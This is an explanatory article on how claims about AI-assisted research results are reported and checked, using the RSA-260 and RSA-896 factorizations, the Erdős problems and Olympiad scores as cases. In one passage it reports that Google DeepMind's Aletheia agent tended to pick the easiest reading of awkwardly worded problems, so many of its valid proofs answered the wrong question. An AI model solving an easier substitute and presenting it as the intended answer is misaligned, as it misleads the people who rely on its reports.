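# How claims of AI-assisted research results are reported and verified

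## The parts of a claim and the ways to check them

An AI-assisted result is a finding, proof, computation or program to which an AI model contributed, however little. People who produce such results often announce them on social media or a company blog before they publish a paper, and journalists then report the announcement. The conventions for documenting this kind of work are still taking shape, according to *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026), which compares mathematical texts by AI systems and by people.

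News readers typically see a result of this kind as a single sentence, such as "An AI factored a record number in two weeks for $400,000." This example is based on a real event of 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a factor of RSA-260. This 260-digit number comes from a list of challenges that the company RSA Security published in 1991. Factoring a number means finding the smaller numbers that multiply to give it. The RSA encryption scheme relies on this being difficult for large numbers.

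### Six claims in one sentence

The sentence about the record number makes or implies six claims:

1. The answer is correct: the posted digits really do divide RSA-260.
2. It is new: nobody had published a factorization of this number, or of a larger one in the series.
3. The method was as described.
4. The AI did the stated share of the work.
5. The work cost the stated time and money.
6. The result matters, to the security of encryption or to a judgement of what AI can do.

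The correctness of Lu's result is easy to check. As Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained, anyone can divide RSA-260 by Lu's 130-digit factor and see that it leaves no remainder. But the factor would pass the same test if Lu had found it by luck, so the division doesn't verify the claims about the method, the AI or the money.

Checking that a result is new requires comparing it with everything already published. For the RSA challenge this takes minutes, because the list is short and public. In *New RSA number factored*, the consultant John D. Cook described RSA-260 as the largest RSA number factored so far. The list covers only public results, so it would not show whether a government agency had secretly factored a larger number. A theorem's novelty is harder to check, because an old paper may contain the theorem in different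 notation. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to working with AI agents in mathematics and machine learning, leaves the human researcher to confirm originality even at the highest level of AI autonomy it describes.

Another useful check is to identify which part of a result is new. Lu's factorization of RSA-260 set a record using an existing algorithm. In *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak summary of Lu's later technical account, kjfriedo reports that Lu ran an optimized version of existing open-source software for the general number field sieve, the standard method for numbers of this size. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher using the company's model Claude broke the record 16 days later by factoring the larger RSA-896.

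The words "an AI factored" are the vaguest in the sentence. According to kjfriedo's summary, Cognition's coding agent Devin helped to write and optimize code for graphics processors, tune parameters and organize the computation, which is a substantial part of the work but far from all of it. To describe the AI's role more exactly, Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose dividing AI-assisted work in information theory into four stages: formulating the problem, finding a solution, verifying it, and turning the machine's output into an explanation that people can follow. They ask authors to disclose the AI's part in each. An AI might find a proof alone after a person has spent months choosing the question, and calling the result "AI-discovered" would hide the person's part.

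The rest of this field calls statements about the AI's share of the work "autonomy claims", and they have no common format yet. The International Science Council's *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) starts with journal articles and leaves code, datasets and grant proposals for later, on the grounds that agreeing about articles alone is already a significant challenge.

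Reported cost and time figures can mislead, and checking that the factor is correct does not verify them. The $400,000 is rounded from Lu's estimate of what equivalent computing would cost at assumed prices. The two weeks are counted from the start of the main computation, so they leave out the preparation.

The result's importance depends largely on facts outside the announcement. RSA-260 has 862 binary digits, or bits, while RSA keys in practical use have about 2,000 or more. Cook estimated that breaking an 862-bit key takes about as much work as breaking a conventional cipher with a 74-bit key. The factorization could therefore be correct, new and cheap without making today's keys breakable.

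Mathematicians do not all give the six claims the same weight. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a paper on AI-guided proofs in a branch of analysis, argues that once a theorem has been stated, proved and responsibly verified, its main value should not depend on how it was found, though the paper still asks for openness about the process. That position is sound for a mathematician who wants to use the theorem. It doesn't help a reader who wants to know what AI systems can now do, because for that reader the main claim is the AI's contribution rather than the theorem. Such a reader also needs to know the total number of attempts, including those that failed.

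Checking one of the six claims can help to check others. Emmanuel Thomé of the French research institute INRIA, who was on the team that factored the previous record number, told Scientific American that factoring RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computing. Once the answer has been verified, an expert can therefore rule out some accounts of the method and cost, but a wide range of methods, budgets and divisions of labour remains possible.

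### Kinds of evidence

A certificate is a piece of data that lets anyone confirm an answer quickly without repeating the work. For example, someone factoring 8,051 by trying the primes in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but someone given 83 as a certificate needs only one division, which gives 97. For a 260-digit number, finding the factors can take enormously more work than checking them, but the check is still arithmetic.

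Most theorems have no such shortcut. The nearest equivalent is a machine-checked proof, which the author writes in a formal language and a small trusted program checks step by step. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, used Lean, one such language, to prove that an algorithm that makes no random choices can find the smallest prime factor of any number $N$ in $N^{o(1)}$ steps, a count that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $N$. The proof runs to about 35,000 lines, but a reader who trusts the checking program needs to study only the 13 lines that state the theorem, to make sure they match the claim in the title.

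Rousseau posted the result before any human-readable explanation existed, so readers could be certain of the theorem without knowing why it holds. They also could infer little about practical code-breaking. The running time for an $n$-bit number is at most $C_k 2^{n/k}$ steps for every $k \ge 1$, but without values for the constants $C_k$, this bound gives no running time for an actual key.

When an answer comes with neither a certificate nor a formal proof, other people can try to obtain it again. This is called reproduction or replication, and the two terms are often confused. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent computational results with the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as obtaining consistent results on the same scientific question with newly collected data.

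The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) makes a similar distinction for the badges it awards to papers. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a different team reproduces a computational result if it uses the authors' own materials, such as their programs, and replicates it if it develops its own materials completely independently. These definitions suit AI-assisted computations better than the National Academies' do, since a factorization involves no data collection. Rerunning Lu's software on RSA-260 would be a reproduction, while writing a new program and factoring a number of the same size at a similar cost would be a replication. Either would help check his account of the method and the expense, but would add nothing to the proof that the factor is correct.

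Until 2020 the ACM used the two words the other way round. Under the older scheme, described in its *Artifact Review and Badging*, a paper earned "Results Replicated" if the second team used some of the authors' materials, and "Results Reproduced" if it used none. The ACM swapped the terms on the advice of the National Information Standards Organization, a US standards body, to match usage in other sciences. It did not change documents that already carried badges, so an older computing paper with a "replicated" badge may have passed only the weaker test.

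Both kinds of repetition have limits. A team that reruns the original code also repeats any mistakes in it. Replication guards against that, but the National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) warns that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct, and a single failure does not refute it. In several systematic efforts to reproduce computational results, more than half of the attempts failed, mainly because the original papers gave too little detail about data, code and workflow. When a company keeps an AI model to itself, outsiders also cannot rerun the part of the work that the model did.

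The remaining kinds of evidence are more familiar. The developer's report is the account given by the people or company that produced the result or built the model. Outside experts can read an argument, search the literature and judge the result's significance. Compute records show which processors ran and for how long. News coverage presents these accounts to the public, sometimes with new comments from experts.

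In the table below, "settles" means that the evidence can answer the question conclusively, and "supports" means that it can make an answer more or less likely. "Testimony" is an account from people who were there, and "relayed" is someone else's retelling of that account. A dash means that the evidence has little or no bearing on the question.

| Part of the claim | Developer's report | Certificate | Machine-checked proof | Expert review | Replication | Compute records | News coverage |
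|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | testimony | settles | settles | supports | supports | – | relayed |
| New | testimony | – | – | supports | – | – | relayed |
| Method as described | testimony | – | – | supports | supports | supports | relayed |
| AI's share | testimony | – | – | supports | supports | – | relayed |
| Cost | testimony | – | – | supports | supports | settles, if outsiders can audit them | relayed |
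| Matters | testimony | – | – | supports | supports | – | relayed |

The two strongest forms of evidence, certificates and machine-checked proofs, apply only to correctness. Not every problem has a certificate, and the formal statement of a machine-checked proof must match the announced claim. Evidence for novelty never rates higher than "supports", because someone could always find an earlier publication. For the AI's share, replication means giving a model the same kind of task again and seeing how far it gets without help. This shows what the model could have done but doesn't establish what it did.

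### From post to encyclopedia

A claim usually starts as a social media post, followed by a company blog post, a paper or code release, an outside check, a news report and an encyclopedia entry, but the order varies. For example, Gudipati submitted an entry on the new prime factor to PrimePages, a reference site on prime numbers, on 4 September 2026, one day after Lu's post but before Lu published his technical account on 9 September.

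Posts are short, and their main fault is that they leave things out. Lu posted the digits and the words "divides RSA-260", but all he said about the method was what looked like a joke about paper and pencil. Scientific American then presumed that he had tested randomly chosen primes and reported that he had seemingly used no AI. His own account, six days after the post, contradicted both. Only Lu and his colleagues could have prevented the error at that stage, and neither he nor Cognition answered the magazine's request for comment. On 9 September its editors amended a sentence about how RSA encryption works, but they left in the guess about the method.

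A company blog supplies the missing method, share and cost, but its author has an interest in how they look. The company can correct the post at any time, while outsiders need code, logs or data to press for a correction. Mathematicians raised a related complaint in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to The Next Web, the practices the declaration opposes include announcing results through press releases. The signatories want named authors to take responsibility for correctness, and they want arguments that anyone can in principle understand without proprietary knowledge or equipment.

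Papers and code releases let reviewers and other researchers find mistakes that they couldn't see from a blog post, and authors can then issue a corrected version. Readers may, however, think an outside check covered more than it did. If an expert confirms a proof, a reporter may write that experts have confirmed "the result", implying that the AI's role and the cost were checked too. The person who did the check can best prevent this by saying what it covered. Similarly, Tian and Narayanan recommend that authors report the verification of their reasoning in papers separately from the certification of their numerical computations.

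Summaries and encyclopedia entries are usually written last and mostly repeat earlier texts. kjfriedo's summary explicitly presents the $414,000 as Lu's estimate, but if another writer drops the words "the author estimates", the figure reads as a fact. After several retellings, a figure that every text takes directly or indirectly from one person can look as if many sources agree on it. False mathematical results spread in a similar way. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warned in remarks that Leiden University (2026) published that errors in easily produced AI-generated drafts are likely to propagate as researchers build new results on them.

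An encyclopedia editor can correct an entry, but usually only after someone has corrected its source. Gudipati's PrimePages entry did not need correcting when Lu's technical account appeared, because it contained the digits, Lu's name, the date and the previous record, but nothing about the method, the AI or the cost.

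## The developer's own report

Most of what the public knows about how Eric Lu factored RSA-260 comes from Lu himself. Only he and his colleagues at Cognition saw what instructions they gave Devin, which runs they abandoned, when a person stepped in and how much money they spent. Outsiders are in the same position with most AI-assisted results. For example, a reader can't tell from a finished proof how many attempts the model took to produce it.

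Details that a final proof doesn't show, such as how the model was prompted and how its answers were checked, can change how impressive a result looks. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price began giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 batches of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), they learned to word their prompts so that the problem seemed easier than it was. Price then had a new copy of the chatbot check each solution, and repeated this until he had one that looked workable.

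Developers also gain from a strong claim. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, a Google DeepMind paper, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) concede that promoters of AI have obvious incentives to exaggerate its mathematical abilities. They add that mathematicians can be tempted to overstate the AI's part in their own work because doing so brings publicity. A mathematician's modesty about their own contribution therefore doesn't guarantee that a claim about the AI's autonomy is accurate.

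There is still a good case for relying on developers' reports. Nobody else has the logs, so a reader who rejects this testimony often has no account of the process at all. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers searched the recorded reasoning of Aletheia, their mathematics agent, to make sure that it had not taken certain solutions directly from published papers. Outsiders could not have done this. (The researchers admit that Aletheia might still have absorbed a solution during training, which the logs would not reveal.)

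A false claim about a checkable result also tends not to last. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced a solution to Erdős Problem 333. He believed it was the first previously unsolved Erdős problem that a language model had resolved fully autonomously. Within hours, another user of the website where he posted it pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had now fallen for this twice, and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully.

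But this argument covers only the claims that outsiders can check. If a developer wrongly stated that nobody had steered the model, the proof would look the same. Even a checkable error is exposed only if someone reads the paper. Thomas Bloom, the University of Manchester mathematician who runs the website, complained to Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI has written and checked, and that no human has read or ever will. Developers' reports are therefore most dependable on correctness, where readers need them least, and are often the only evidence of the AI's share of the work and the number of failed attempts.

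### Ten "unsolved" problems

Bloom started his website, erdosproblems.com, in 2023 to track the problems Erdős scattered across more than a thousand papers. The site labels each problem, roughly, as "open" or "solved". In October 2025, OpenAI staff misread the word "open" and announced a breakthrough that had not happened.

The work behind the announcement was a literature search. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been trying ChatGPT to look for earlier publications. He told Scientific American that when he entered one of the Erdős problems, the chatbot responded that there was a reference. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently taken leave from his academic post to work for OpenAI. The two used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to eleven more.

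Sellke's post about this was fairly careful. He wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

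Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". As Fortune (2025) reported, he explained that "open" on his site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis mocked the claim, and Weil deleted his post.

The announcement was right that GPT-5 had located solutions, and the solutions were correct, as far as anyone has said. The claim of novelty was wrong because it turned "listed as open" into "previously unsolved". Some critics then overcorrected. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. By Sawhney's account, the model's output attributed the answer to an existing paper. OpenAI's staff, not the model,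 described the finds as solutions to unsolved problems.

Sawhney and Sellke gave a fuller account a month later in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They explain that an "open" label means in practice that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. At the end of that October, 685 of the 1,105 problems on Bloom's site were labelled open. Besides the full solutions, the paper lists ten problems for which the search found noteworthy partial progress in the literature, and one, Problem 1041, for which it corrected a misprint in the statement. These eleven appear to be what Weil meant by "progress on 11 others".

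AI was still useful for searching the literature. A result can go unnoticed for decades because its author never connected it with Erdős. For instance, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, but the paper's authors seem not to have known that they were answering him. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column of Bloom's site in the months after the episode, mostly through literature searches of this kind.

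In its next big Erdős announcement, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a statement about points in the plane that Erdős made in 1946. This time it also published a companion paper in which nine mathematicians discussed the proof. Bloom was one of them, according to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026). Such experts can judge from a proof whether it is correct and important, but they can't tell from it how many other problems the model had tried.

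### Two gold medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems. They must write out proofs, and human markers award up to 42 points in total, so a claimed score depends partly on who marked the proofs.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. According to Gizmodo, 67 of the 630 human contestants also won gold. The IMO's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers. OpenAI had not entered the contest and recruited former medallists to grade its answers, so Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores* described its score as still awaiting the IMO's confirmation.

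OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, and Google DeepMind followed on the Monday. Critics complained that early publicity would take attention away from the students. Hassabis said the IMO board had asked all AI laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received their due acclaim, in a statement the programmer Willison reproduced on his weblog. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that his company had spoken to a board member before publishing. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), the organisers had asked the companies they were working with to wait until 28 July. Google DeepMind therefore also published before the requested date, though Hassabis said it had received permission. OpenAI was outside the official arrangement and may never have received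 the same request.

The official marks are the better evidence, even though both companies reported the same score. The coordinators had just marked the students' papers to the same standard, and Google DeepMind did not choose them. But any marker, official or recruited, sees only the written answer, which doesn't show how much computing the company used, whether anyone helped the model, or how many drafts the company discarded.

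The organisers of the 2026 contest in Shanghai controlled more of the process. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse report published by GMA Network, says that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company known in English as RedNote, said that the rules prohibited human intervention during testing and that the IMO's organisers graded the answers. The company reported a score of 42 out of 42 for its model dots-note-3.0, and Huawei reported the same score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks.

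A deadline limits how much help a company can give its model, but outsiders still have to take the company's word that it gave none. Reports of the two perfect scores also differed on who was first. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited RedNote alone, while Agence France-Presse described both companies as the first to announce their scores. RedNote made a narrower claim, that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging process. The qualification matters because Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 questions to four other leading models and said that all of them scored 42. His result rests on his own account, but other people can easily repeat the test.

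### Counting the failures

Readers of an Olympiad score know that there were six problems, so they can work out the success rate. With open research problems, a developer can try hundreds, announce the three that were solved, and never mention the rest.

Google DeepMind published one of the fullest counts so far. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe what happened when they gave Aletheia all 700 problems then marked "open" on Bloom's site. They included every problem because people tend to report only successes in public forums, which gives an incomplete picture of what AI can do.

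Aletheia has three parts built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. One writes a solution, another checks it for mistakes, and a third revises it. They repeat this until the checker approves an answer or the attempts run out. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct, which mathematicians then graded. Most of the graders were not specialists in the relevant areas, so they quickly narrowed the pool and passed the remaining answers to a smaller group of experts. The graders could not give a clear verdict on 12 answers, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, they found 137 fundamentally flawed.

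| Stage | Number | Share of all 700 problems | Share of the 200 graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% | – |
| Answers that Aletheia's checker passed | 212 | 30.3% | – |
| Answers with a clear grade | 200 | 28.6% | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| No earlier solution known | 4 | 0.6% | 2.0% |

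A report on the same week's work can therefore accurately give a success rate of 31.5% or 0.6%. The largest avoidable confusion is between the 63 valid proofs and the 13 that answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 answered a different question, often because an awkwardly worded problem had a trivial reading. Feng and colleagues say that Aletheia tended to choose the interpretation that was easiest to answer. Misstated problems cause similar trouble for machine-checked proofs.

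The count in the last row fell as people searched the literature. A revision on 5 February 2026 reclassified Problem 935 as a rediscovery, leaving five apparently new solutions. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, which the same group posted a few days later, gives four, although one sentence explaining the "four" still lists five problem numbers, including 935. If even the developers have trouble keeping the count consistent, there is little reason to treat the first announced figure as final.

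The 0.6% isn't a general measure of Aletheia's ability either. Nobody knows how many of the 700 problems were actually unsolved. The authors concluded that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The set also contains famous problems that specialists have failed to solve for decades. The authors also say that a much stronger version of the underlying model was available by January 2026.

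To avoid further confusion, Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 answers into four categories. Two were complete new solutions, and two were new solutions to part of a problem. Four were "independent rediscoveries", meaning that Aletheia found a solution and people later found another in the literature. The remaining five were "literature identification", meaning that Aletheia identified an existing solution. All ten solutions that Weil announced would have belonged in this last category, and labeling them that way would have prevented the mistake.

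One of Aletheia's five literature identifications was Problem 333. The run that produced this identification ended more than two weeks before Barreto's Christmas announcement, but Google DeepMind did not publish its results until 29 January. Barreto, who later became a co-author of the study, could have avoided his error if the company had published them before his announcement.

An accuracy figure can also leave out the questions a system didn't answer. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia was right more than 82% of the time when it gave an answer, but it answered fewer than 60% of the questions, so it got roughly half of the whole set right. Choosing the test problems after seeing the results can also bias a comparison. The authors report that Deep Think, without Aletheia's checking system, solved 8 of the 13 problems with about twice the computing per problem. This comparison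 favours Aletheia, since the 13 problems were selected because Aletheia had solved them.

The same paper gives no comparable count for its most impressive results. Three of its research papers came from a wider effort to test models on research problems, and the paper reports only that the AI made no autonomous progress on most of those problems.

In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that is the cost of each attempt, each success cost about 39 times as much. The second team used only problems that someone had already written in formal logic, so the two studies used different sets of problems and are not evidence that the success rate quadrupled.

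The best protection is to fix the list of problems before anyone attempts them. Epoch AI (2026), a research organization, did this with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that were all open when it created the benchmark in August 2026. At the latest count, 17 had been solved, and Epoch AI lists every solution, whether or not AI was involved. For solutions from its own tests, it names the model and date and links to the proof and full transcript where these are public. The 25% solved includes solutions from anyone, so it is not a particular model's success rate, but nobody can raise this figure by leaving out failures.

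Surveys of published papers cannot supply a missing denominator. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which collects papers claiming AI-assisted progress on open problems, warns readers not to treat its sample as a definitive count of problems AI has solved.

### Proposals for fuller reports

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng and colleagues also propose a standard way to describe the AI's share. They borrow the idea from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, but separate how much the AI did from how much the result matters. Their scale for the AI's share has three levels:

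- **H, primarily human:** People produced the core mathematics. The AI's contributions, if any, were minor, such as literature searches or routine proofs that the author could have written.
- **C, collaboration:** The people and the AI each contributed something essential.
- **A, essentially autonomous:** The AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention, though human authors remain responsible for the paper.

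A second scale runs from 0, for results of negligible novelty, to 4, for a landmark comparable to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Level 2 covers anything publishable in an ordinary research journal, and Level 3 covers major advances of the kind that appear in the top five general journals. The authors rate most of their new Erdős solutions A0. Their highest rating for an autonomous result is A2, given to a paper that computes eigenweights, certain constants in arithmetic geometry. They rate nothing at Level 3 or 4.

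Separating the two scales is useful because headlines tend to merge them. "AI autonomously solves a problem that stood for decades" accurately describes an A0 result, but most readers would take it to mean A3 or A4. The letters are less helpful when the AI's contribution is hard to isolate. If a conversation with a chatbot leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the chatbot contributes no mathematics of its own, the authors classify the work as H, even if it would never have happened without the conversation.

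The scale also fits theorems better than computations. Lu used a factoring method that people had devised long before, which suggests Level H for RSA-260. But Devin's work on the code was more than a minor contribution, which suggests Level C. The developer would have to choose between the two levels, and nobody outside Cognition could fully check the choice.

The paper's other proposal, a "human-AI interaction card", addresses this problem with a short table of who asked for what and what the AI returned, and a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the eigenweights paper has three exchanges. In each, a person asked Aletheia to compute the constants for a different family of mathematical groups and received a correct solution. Another card covers a paper on networks, for which Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas and the human authors worked out the details, replacing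 some of its arguments with simpler ones. Many readers would expect the opposite division of work from the word "assisted".

The authors suggest publishing at least the most important prompts and outputs for any result at Level C or A, so that outsiders can judge an autonomy claim. However, the developer still decides where the card's account begins. Before the three successful exchanges, researchers had tested models on a special case of the eigenweights problem, and at first every model failed. The card omits this history, though the paper describes it.

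Google DeepMind has applied the levels and cards to its own work. Other groups have mostly developed their own scales, so "Level 4" now has several incompatible meanings, and readers learn very little from a claim of "Level 4 autonomy" that doesn't name the scale. Feng and colleagues use Level 4 for a landmark result, whoever produced it. In *The Agentic Researcher*, it is the highest degree of autonomy, but a person still occasionally reviews the work and corrects its course. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) reserves its fourth level for research that an AI controls, carries out and validates. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a mathematics model, has a fifth level for systems that also choose their own research questions.

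Some collections use simpler labels. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a list of research problems with recent solutions, describes the AI's role in one word, such as "none" or "assist". The records in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* name the models, which is more specific but can be just as hard to interpret. For example, its entry for the disproof of a 1979 conjecture lists five models from three companies, but the names alone don't show what each contributed.

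The most widely used record is a public wiki page that Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, set up to track AI contributions to Erdős problems. Anyone can look up a problem there instead of relying on the original announcement. The Decoder reports that Tao warns that the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones have received little serious study. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of AI's mathematical ability. Tao has also observed that the solutions AI produced entirely by itself tended to be short and to use standard techniques, and that many closely resembled earlier published work.

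Journalists and researchers use the page as a reference. Scientific American took its figure of about 100 problems that AI tools had helped move into the "solved" column from the page. Google DeepMind's researchers cite it, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a survey from November, still refers readers to it. People who repeat the numbers don't always include the caveats. By August 2026 Tao had stepped back from the Erdős problems community to focus on other work.

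## Answers that anyone can check

Anyone with a computer can check a factorization, so it doesn't need graders. The RSA factorizations of autumn 2026 show which parts of a claim such a check can and can't verify.

### The RSA numbers

RSA Laboratories, the research arm of RSA Security, published 54 challenge numbers from 1991 onwards. Each is the product of two primes and has between 100 and 617 decimal digits. The company ended the challenge in 2007 and withdrew the remaining prizes, but people continued to work on the numbers and had factored the 26 smallest by November 2026.

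RSA numbers are named in two ways. Most of the older names give the length in decimal digits, so RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits. Later names give the length in binary digits, or bits, so RSA-896 has 896 bits, which is 270 decimal digits. RSA-270 also has 270 decimal digits but only 895 bits, so it is slightly smaller than RSA-896.

Multiplying two 130-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes 16,900 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop finishes in well under a thousandth of a second. Recovering the factors from the product is far harder. More than $10^{127}$ primes are smaller than the smaller factor of RSA-260, and a machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need over $10^{107}$ years to try them all. Guessing primes at random would be just as impractical.

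Cook (2018) points out in *RSA numbers and factoring* that nobody has proved that factoring has to be so much harder than multiplying, and that some products have a special structure that makes them much easier to factor. Some record claims for quantum computers, for example, used numbers whose two factors are so close together that a few steps of a 17th-century method finds them. RSA Laboratories fixed its list years in advance, so neither Lu nor anyone else could set a record by choosing a convenient number.

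### Checking the factors

Suppose someone claims that the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. The check has three steps:

1. **Multiply** the factors: 83 × 97 = 8,051.
2. **Compare** the product with the original number, digit by digit.
3. **Test** that both factors are prime. Any composite number below 100 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and none of these divides 83 or 97.

Checking the factors doesn't show how they were found. A patient person could find 83 by trying primes in order. *Integer Factoring Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, obtains the same pair with Pollard's rho method, which computes a sequence of remainders until two of them differ by a multiple of an unknown factor. Someone else might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or $90^2 - 7^2$, which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

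Anyone can check the record numbers the same way, though the multiplication is longer. Stephen Weis, the Anthropic researcher who factored RSA-896, posted the number and both of its 135-digit factors on his website. A pocket calculator is enough for part of the check. The factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. Rounded and written in scientific notation, the factors begin with 6.37 and 6.47, which multiply to about 41.2, and RSA-896 begins with 412. A wrong pair could pass both tests, so a proper check requires multiplying the full factors, which takes one line of code in a language such as Python.

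Lu posted only the smaller factor of RSA-260, but dividing RSA-260 by it gives the other. Gudipati's PrimePages entry lists the second factor, which also has 130 digits, as a prime. The two factors end in 581 and 379. Multiplying those endings gives 220,199, which has the same last three digits as RSA-260.

Trial division would take as long as factoring, so computers test whether numbers of this size are prime using a theorem by Pierre de Fermat. By this theorem, if $p$ is prime and doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$. For example, $2^{8050}$ leaves a different remainder when divided by 8,051, which proves that 8,051 is composite without revealing its factors. A computer can do this test on a 135-digit number with about 450 squarings, keeping only the remainder each time.

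A few composite numbers pass Fermat's test, so standard software uses a stricter version, the Miller–Rabin test. Each round uses a randomly chosen $a$, and a composite number passes at most a quarter of the time. The chance that it passes 40 rounds is below one in $10^{24}$. For complete certainty, other programs can prove within seconds that a number of this size is prime.

*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, marks the factorizations of RSA-260, RSA-270 and RSA-896 as "Verified p×q=N" and offers Python code so that visitors can repeat the check. The factors are indisputably correct. The label doesn't cover the computing times that the site lists in the same entries for RSA-260 and RSA-896, but a hurried reader could easily assume that it does.

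### From RSA-250 to RSA-270

Fabrice Boudot and five colleagues held the integer factoring record before 2026. According to *Integer Factoring Records*, they factored RSA-240 on 2 December 2019 and RSA-250 less than three months later. The previous record had stood for almost ten years.

| Date | Event | Size of the number | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2020 | Boudot and colleagues factor RSA-250 | 829 bits | Yes |
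| 3 September 2026 | Lu posts a factor of RSA-260 | 862 bits | Yes |
| 9 September 2026 | Lu publishes a technical account, "Factoring RSA-260" | – | – |
| 19 September 2026 | Weis factors RSA-896 | 896 bits | Yes |
| November 2026 | Lu factors RSA-270 | 895 bits | No |

Lu's factorization of RSA-270 was not a record, because RSA-896, which is one bit longer, had already been factored. The *Is RSA broken?* entry for RSA-270 credits Lu and links to a post on mersenneforum, a discussion board popular with people who factor large numbers. The entry describes the method as a number field sieve on graphics processors (GPUs) but does not name an AI agent.

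### How the number field sieve works

The general number field sieve builds on the difference of squares used to factor 8,051. If $x^2$ and $y^2$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$, then $n$ divides $(x-y)(x+y)$, and the greatest common divisor of $n$ and $x-y$ is often a factor of $n$ other than 1 and $n$. For random pairs of this kind, the chance of success is at least one half, according to *Factorization of a 768-Bit RSA Modulus*, the paper on the 2009 record.

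For a 260-digit number, nobody can find such a pair directly. The sieve instead assembles one from a large number of partial results called relations. The number 8,051 can illustrate this too, if we ignore the shortcut through $90^2$. We look for squares that exceed 8,051 by a number with only small prime factors:

| $x$ | $x^2 - 8{,}051$ | Prime factors |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | 230 | 2 × 5 × 23 |
| 93 | 598 | 2 × 13 × 23 |
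| 106 | 3,185 | 5 × 7 × 7 × 13 |

None of the numbers in the middle column is a square, but their product is $20{,}930^2$, because every prime appears in it an even number of times. So $(91 \times 93 \times 106)^2$ and $20{,}930^2$ leave the same remainder when divided by 8,051. When the unsquared numbers are divided by 8,051, 91 × 93 × 106 leaves a remainder of 3,417 and 20,930 leaves 4,828. These differ by 1,411, and the greatest common divisor of 1,411 and 8,051 is 83.

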